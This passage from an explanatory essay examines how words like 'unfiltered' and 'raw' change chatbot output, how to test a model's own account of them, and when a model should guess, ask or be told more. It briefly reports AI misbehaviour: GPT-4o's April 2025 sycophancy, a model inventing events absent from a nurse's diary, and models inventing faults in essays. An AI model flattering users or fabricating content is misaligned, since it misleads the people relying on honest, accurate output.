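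Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain circuits that adjust their posture.

Another experiment shows that a model can use information without having it ready to report. Claude read a passage set in the past and predicted the next word in the right tense, but the pattern for "past" never became active. When the researchers put a question about the time of the events before the same passage, the pattern did appear while Claude was reading.

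A model could therefore respond consistently to "unfiltered" while being unable to report most of what drives the response. Asking about the word could also create a reportable interpretation that wasn't there when the model wrote the account. These results come from Claude models, and the lens works best for concepts with one-word names, so the 6–7% figure is not a limit on what every model can report.

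Researchers could also use the lens, instead of persona vectors, to measure a loaded word's effect before the model starts writing. Applied at the end of the nurse's prompt, for example, it might show whether "unfiltered" activates "honest" or "pain".

### A way to check what a model says about "unfiltered"

A user who can't see a model's activations can still test its account of how it reads a word by combining plug-in evaluation with ordinary comparisons. The user needs a fixed version of the model, a new chat for every request, and a source document, such as the nurse's diary, to check the accounts against.

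The tester begins by asking the model what "unfiltered" means in "Write an unfiltered account of my first year as a nurse". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between runs, just as its answers do, so one reply isn't enough. If 20 replies all define the word as "honest and complete", the model has a stable definition, but it may not follow it when it writes. If the replies differ, the model may have no default reading, or the question may have been too vague.

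In other new chats, the tester asks the model to predict how its unfiltered accounts would differ from its plain ones. The question should be specific, such as how many accounts out of 100 would describe distress and how many would contain an event that isn't in the diary. A different model should also make these predictions about the first model. An accurate forecast from the first model is useful, but if the other model is just as accurate, the forecast probably reflects general knowledge about chatbots. A clear advantage for the first model would be some evidence of privileged access, although the other model might just be worse at predicting. If the first model's forecast is wrong, it may still understand the word and only be bad at predicting itself.

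The next step is to put the model's definition in the prompt in place of "unfiltered" and generate many accounts with each version. The tester shouldn't ask for explanations in the same chats, since *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a request for an explanation can itself affect how well a model performs. Here are some invented results from raters who couldn't see the prompts:

| Prompt | Accounts that describe distress | Accounts with an invented event |
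|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 4% |
| With "unfiltered" | 60% | 24% |
| With the model's definition | 56% | 6% |

For distress, the definition closes (56 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 90% of the gap between the plain and the unfiltered accounts. For invented events, it closes only (6 − 4) / (24 − 4) = 10%. The definition would therefore capture most of what "unfiltered" does to the mood but miss almost all of the fabrication. A tester who measured only distress wouldn't have noticed this, just as the strange description of the wrong-answer word couldn't be seen from a score for wrongness.

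If the definition reproduces every change the tester measures, the nurse can use it instead of the adjective and delete any part she doesn't want. But this wouldn't prove that the model was already following the definition. "Lack" and the single-sentence word both shortened Gemma's answers, and neither Gemma's invented Greek nor the shared effect explains how. If the definition has little effect, "unfiltered" probably does something that the definition leaves out, which would fit association or a change of character, though the definition might just be badly worded.

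A dictionary definition of about the same length is a good control. If "not toned down, censored or edited" works as well as the model's own wording, the self-report adds nothing. The tester should also check the model's definition for new loaded words. If the model defines "unfiltered" as "brutally honest", a match shows only that the two expressions have similar effects, and the tester should ask for plainer language and repeat the test.

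If the nurse wants to know why the account is bleak, she can ask the model and then test its answer. Suppose it says it wrote about exhaustion because her diary mentions so many night shifts. She could remove the night shifts from the diary and request the account again several times. If the exhaustion stays, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If it disappears, the night shifts did matter, though the model may have identified them as she would have, by rereading the diary and looking for something tiring.

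## Should the model guess, ask, or be told more?

Testing one adjective this way takes a lot of work, and the nurse would rather have had the right account the first time. The chatbot could have guessed correctly what she meant by "raw" or asked her before writing, or she could have written a longer instruction that didn't depend on the word. The best choice depends mostly on how bad a wrong answer would be and whether anyone is there to correct it.

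### Letting the model guess

The case for guessing is that a wrong guess is usually easy to correct. If the nurse wanted notes but gets a confession, she can say so and have the notes a few seconds later. She may not know what she wants until she sees a version she dislikes. A model that guesses well also saves her from spelling out what almost everyone would want.

Yang and colleagues' study gives some idea of how good these guesses are. For each of three tasks, they collected possible requirements from developers' existing prompts, from GPT-4o's ideas about what could go wrong, and from its criticisms of smaller models' answers. Three people chose the ones they considered important, leaving 20 per task. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20, in a rotation that included and omitted every requirement equally often. A script or a language model then checked each output against each requirement.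 A person who reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But even without being told, the models almost always met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so developers seem to ask for much that they would get anyway.

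Style was harder to guess. In 32.0% of cases, models met an unstated style requirement almost every time, compared with 39.9% for content and a much larger share for format. Only about 10 of the 60 requirements concerned style, and the study didn't test words like "raw". Still, the difference makes sense, because readers disagree about how enthusiastic a travel adviser should be.

The guesses were also unstable. A model might meet an unstated requirement with one prompt and miss it with another that differed only in which other requirements it listed. After setting aside requirements that conflicted with each other, Yang and colleagues found that success rates varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8% for stated requirements and more than 7% for unstated ones. A developer who adds a line about visas could therefore change whether the chatbot gives safety advice to solo travellers.

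Model updates caused similar problems. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 22.9% of the results got worse. Among results for unstated requirements, 5.9% fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated requirements.

Developers also change a chatbot's tone on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.2 Instant was made more conversational by default on January 22 and more "measured and grounded in tone" on February 10. The nurse could have sent the same sentence after each change and received different accounts. This would matter to a hospital that had built the sentence into a tool, though hardly to someone who wanted a single account.

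### Asking first

Asking makes most sense when the user can answer in seconds and a wrong guess would waste minutes. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives an example of ambiguity about tone. A user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband, and the model should ask whether the card should be romantic, funny or both. OpenAI counts immediately writing a generic card as a violation. But if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters, since the user can easily correct it.

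OpenAI wants the model to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of the user's time. A simple version of this is to ask whenever

(probability of a wrong guess) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of answering the question)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of misunderstanding "raw". If it guessed wrong, the nurse would lose five minutes reading the wrong account and requesting another, while answering a question would take her half a minute. Guessing would waste 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes of her time on average, so the model should ask. If the chance of a mistake were 5%, guessing would waste only a quarter of a minute on average, so the model should guess. The break-even point is 10%, though it would be lower if the wrong account might upset her.

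Asking only works if the model recognises that it might be wrong. Yang and colleagues cite several studies, including one on software engineering, which found that language models often struggle to detect ambiguity in users' requests. Ambiguity in tone is probably even harder to detect than ambiguity about facts. A question about "the Giants" could refer to several sports teams, and the model can't list the players until it has picked one. But it can write a fluent page in response to "raw" without explicitly choosing between the word's senses. If training has tied the word closely to pain, other readings might influence the output too little to prompt a question.

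An experimenter could check this by sending the nurse's request in 50 new chats, and in 50 more with an added sentence explaining that "raw" is her editor's word for an unchecked draft. A model that responds to the ambiguity should ask about tone more often in the first set. If it asks equally often in both, the question is probably a habit. To test whether asking helps, the experimenter would answer the model's questions and have the nurse compare the resulting accounts with ones written without questions.

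Asking what "raw" means also does little to prevent side effects. If the nurse answers "frank, please", the chatbot might still add a death that isn't in her diary, because the death has nothing to do with any meaning of "raw". To prevent this, the chatbot would have to anticipate its own mistake and ask whether it may use events from outside the diary.

Sometimes the model has nobody to ask. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to translate some code and output only the result. If the model responded with a question, the developer's software might try to run the question as code. Grok, replying to a public thread on X, couldn't have stopped to ask xAI how far to take "tell it like it is".

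A model can also combine guessing and asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, OpenAI wants the model to attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it answers, so the user can redirect it partway through. If the plan were to write "a painful personal confession", the nurse could object before reading one. She would still need to check the account for invented events, because the model may do things that aren't in its plan.

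### Telling the model more

The nurse knows what the account is for, but a model can only estimate that from her message and anything it has stored about her. If she states the purpose in her instruction, she doesn't have to rely on the model's default reading, and the instruction is more likely to keep working when the developer updates the model. She can also check the result against what she asked for.

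Yang and colleagues found that models meet stated requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When a prompt stated 19 of a task's 20 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, an explanation of code is harder to keep accessible to beginners if it also has to describe the error handling. In about 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than 5%. But large drops also occurred without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt contained 19 requirements. The researchers attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

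They found the same pattern in two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where the average fell from 95.0% to 78.5%. The models in this part of the study are old, and current ones may follow 19 requirements better. Few people would give a chatbot that many, but system prompts often contain more.

A longer prompt isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's automatic prompt optimiser expanded Yang and colleagues' prompts from roughly 300 tokens to between 664 and 1,233, but the longer prompts didn't consistently work better. The researchers then used a program that tried different subsets of the requirements and kept the best. It improved the average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program could drop requirements that the model already met by default, which left the model fewer instructions to follow.

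The difficulty is knowing what to include, since people often discover a requirement only when an output breaks it. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer has to read to find a problem:

N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Here c is how sure the developer wants to be of finding the problem, and p is the chance that any one output reveals it. This chance is the product of the chance that the requirement applies, the chance that the output breaks it, and the chance that the developer notices.

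Suppose a developer builds a tool that gives "unfiltered" feedback on essays. A fifth of the essays are about something personal, and the tool insults the writer in half of those cases. If the developer recognises every insult, the chance p of spotting the problem in any one output is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the developer needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer recognises only half of the insults, p falls to 0.05 and the number of outputs rises to 59. Testing the tool only on essays about impersonal topics, such as the French Revolution, won't reveal the problem.

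### Learning what a user likes

A chatbot could avoid both questions and long prompts by learning a user's taste. The simplest way is to offer a setting. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. But a person may want a blunt opinion of a business plan and a gentle one of a poem about their father, so a single setting won't suit every request.

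In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether models can learn style preferences that users never state. This is hard to measure with an LLM judge. When the researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, a judge scored its personalisation at 1.78, against 0.81 for a generic reply. The judge was apparently rewarding the model for sounding familiar with the user.

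They got around this with simulated users whose preferences were random. Each user's messages had a trait, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table linked that trait to a preference about replies. In one run, enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive replies, and in another they might dislike them. Guessing from stereotypes therefore couldn't help. A user's score for a reply is

score = Σ (strength of preference for a quality) × (how strongly the reply shows it)

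where the strength is negative if the user dislikes the quality. Suppose a biased judge rates every reply 8 for persuasiveness. Users who like persuasive replies then contribute +8 and users who dislike them contribute −8, and because both are equally likely, the bias averages out to zero. A model that ignores the user's history can't beat zero on average, however polished its replies are.

The best method used a small classifier that read a user's earlier messages and predicted one strong preference. The system then added an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt. With Qwen-3.5-27B, about 64% of users, leaving out ties, got a reply that scored better than the unpersonalised one (a ratio of 1.79 better to 1 worse), compared with 50% for a method that learned nothing.

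This improvement is modest, and it came under favourable conditions. The system trained on 4,000 simulated users who could score any reply on request, and each test user usually had only one trait. But random preferences may be harder to learn than real ones, since the way people write probably reveals something about what they like to read.

The method still depends on style words, because it adds the preference it identifies to the prompt as an instruction, and that instruction can have side effects like any other. A system that correctly learned that the nurse likes candour might add "be blunt" to her prompt and produce insults.

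### What "unfiltered" changes under OpenAI's rules

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI distinguishes defaults that a user has to override explicitly from weaker ones, called guidelines, that context alone can override. For example, the model avoids swearing by default, but a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts this guideline without mentioning swearing. A request for an "unfiltered" opinion could do the same. The model therefore has to judge which unstated changes a request implies.

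The rule against flattery is the stronger kind of default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level rules, which only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI writes in its own post about that edition that its models should give critical feedback when appropriate. The Decoder quotes the company as wanting them to behave like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

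A student who asks for an opinion of an essay should get honest criticism without having to ask for it to be "unfiltered". If the model already gives honest criticism, adding the word won't make the reply much more candid, and may mainly make the same criticisms harsher in tone.

Users have had good reason not to rely on getting an honest opinion by default. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. With a model like that, "unfiltered" might be the right word to get an ordinary honest opinion. The same prompt could then make a more candid successor needlessly cruel, much as Cursor's instruction to be thorough backfired with GPT-5.

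OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. With *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

Two of the October rules bear on requests for a model's "raw feelings". The model shouldn't confidently claim to have or to lack subjective experience. It is allowed to write untrue things where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, as in fiction. A picture of an anguished robot might count as fiction, but the user who typed "shows your raw feelings" may have expected a truthful report. The nurse's account is a clearer case, because she would expect it to be true.

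OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since that edition, in December 2025 and August 2026. According to its summaries of the changes, the August update clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, which could apply to a prompt that assumes ChatGPT remembers its training. The summaries don't mention the rules on ambiguity.

### Rewriting the essay request

Someone who types "give me your unfiltered opinion of my essay" could want several things, including an honest verdict, a complete list of faults or a savage review. A clearer request would leave out "unfiltered" and describe the feedback. If the writer wants an honest verdict and has time to revise, it might look like this:

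> This essay is for a scholarship application, and I have a week to revise it. Would the argument convince a reader who doesn't know me? Name up to three weaknesses, worst first, and quote the passage that shows each one. Be direct. You don't need to soften criticism or balance it with praise. Criticise the essay, not me, and leave out sarcasm and swearing. If you find fewer than three weaknesses, tell me.

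Each addition rules out a reading that the original request allowed.

| Addition | Reading it rules out |
|---|---|
| Whether the argument would convince a stranger | A general reaction to the topic, or a performance of the model's hidden feelings about reading essays |
| Up to three weaknesses, worst first | "Nothing removed", with every misplaced comma on the list |
| No need to soften criticism or add praise | The usual polite review, with the main problem buried in the fourth paragraph |
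| Criticise the essay, without sarcasm or swearing | "Brutal", with insults to show how honest the review is |
| Only faults in the text, even if there are fewer than three | "Unfiltered" as a demand for bad news, with exaggerated or invented faults |

The last row matters because asking for weaknesses creates a new risk. A model told to find three faults in a good essay may invent one, as Llama 3 8B did with its breakthrough on Mars. Asking for quotations makes an invented fault easier to catch, since the writer can check whether the quoted passage exists and has the fault.

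The rewrite still contains a style word, "direct", which could have side effects. Banning sarcasm might also introduce a trace of it, since forbidden topics leaked into stories. If that happened, the writer could delete the ban and see whether the feedback improved. A 50-word limit would also be risky, because concise replies can seem less expert.

The rewrite suits only one kind of writer. Someone who wants to laugh at an old school essay with friends might ask the model to review it "like a theatre critic who has missed the last train home", and would want sarcasm rather than a balanced assessment.

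To test the rewrite, the writer could try both versions of the request several times on a strong essay and a weak one, in new chats. Useful criticism should include more serious complaints about the weak essay. If "unfiltered" produces equally harsh reviews of both, the harshness comes more from the word than from the essay.
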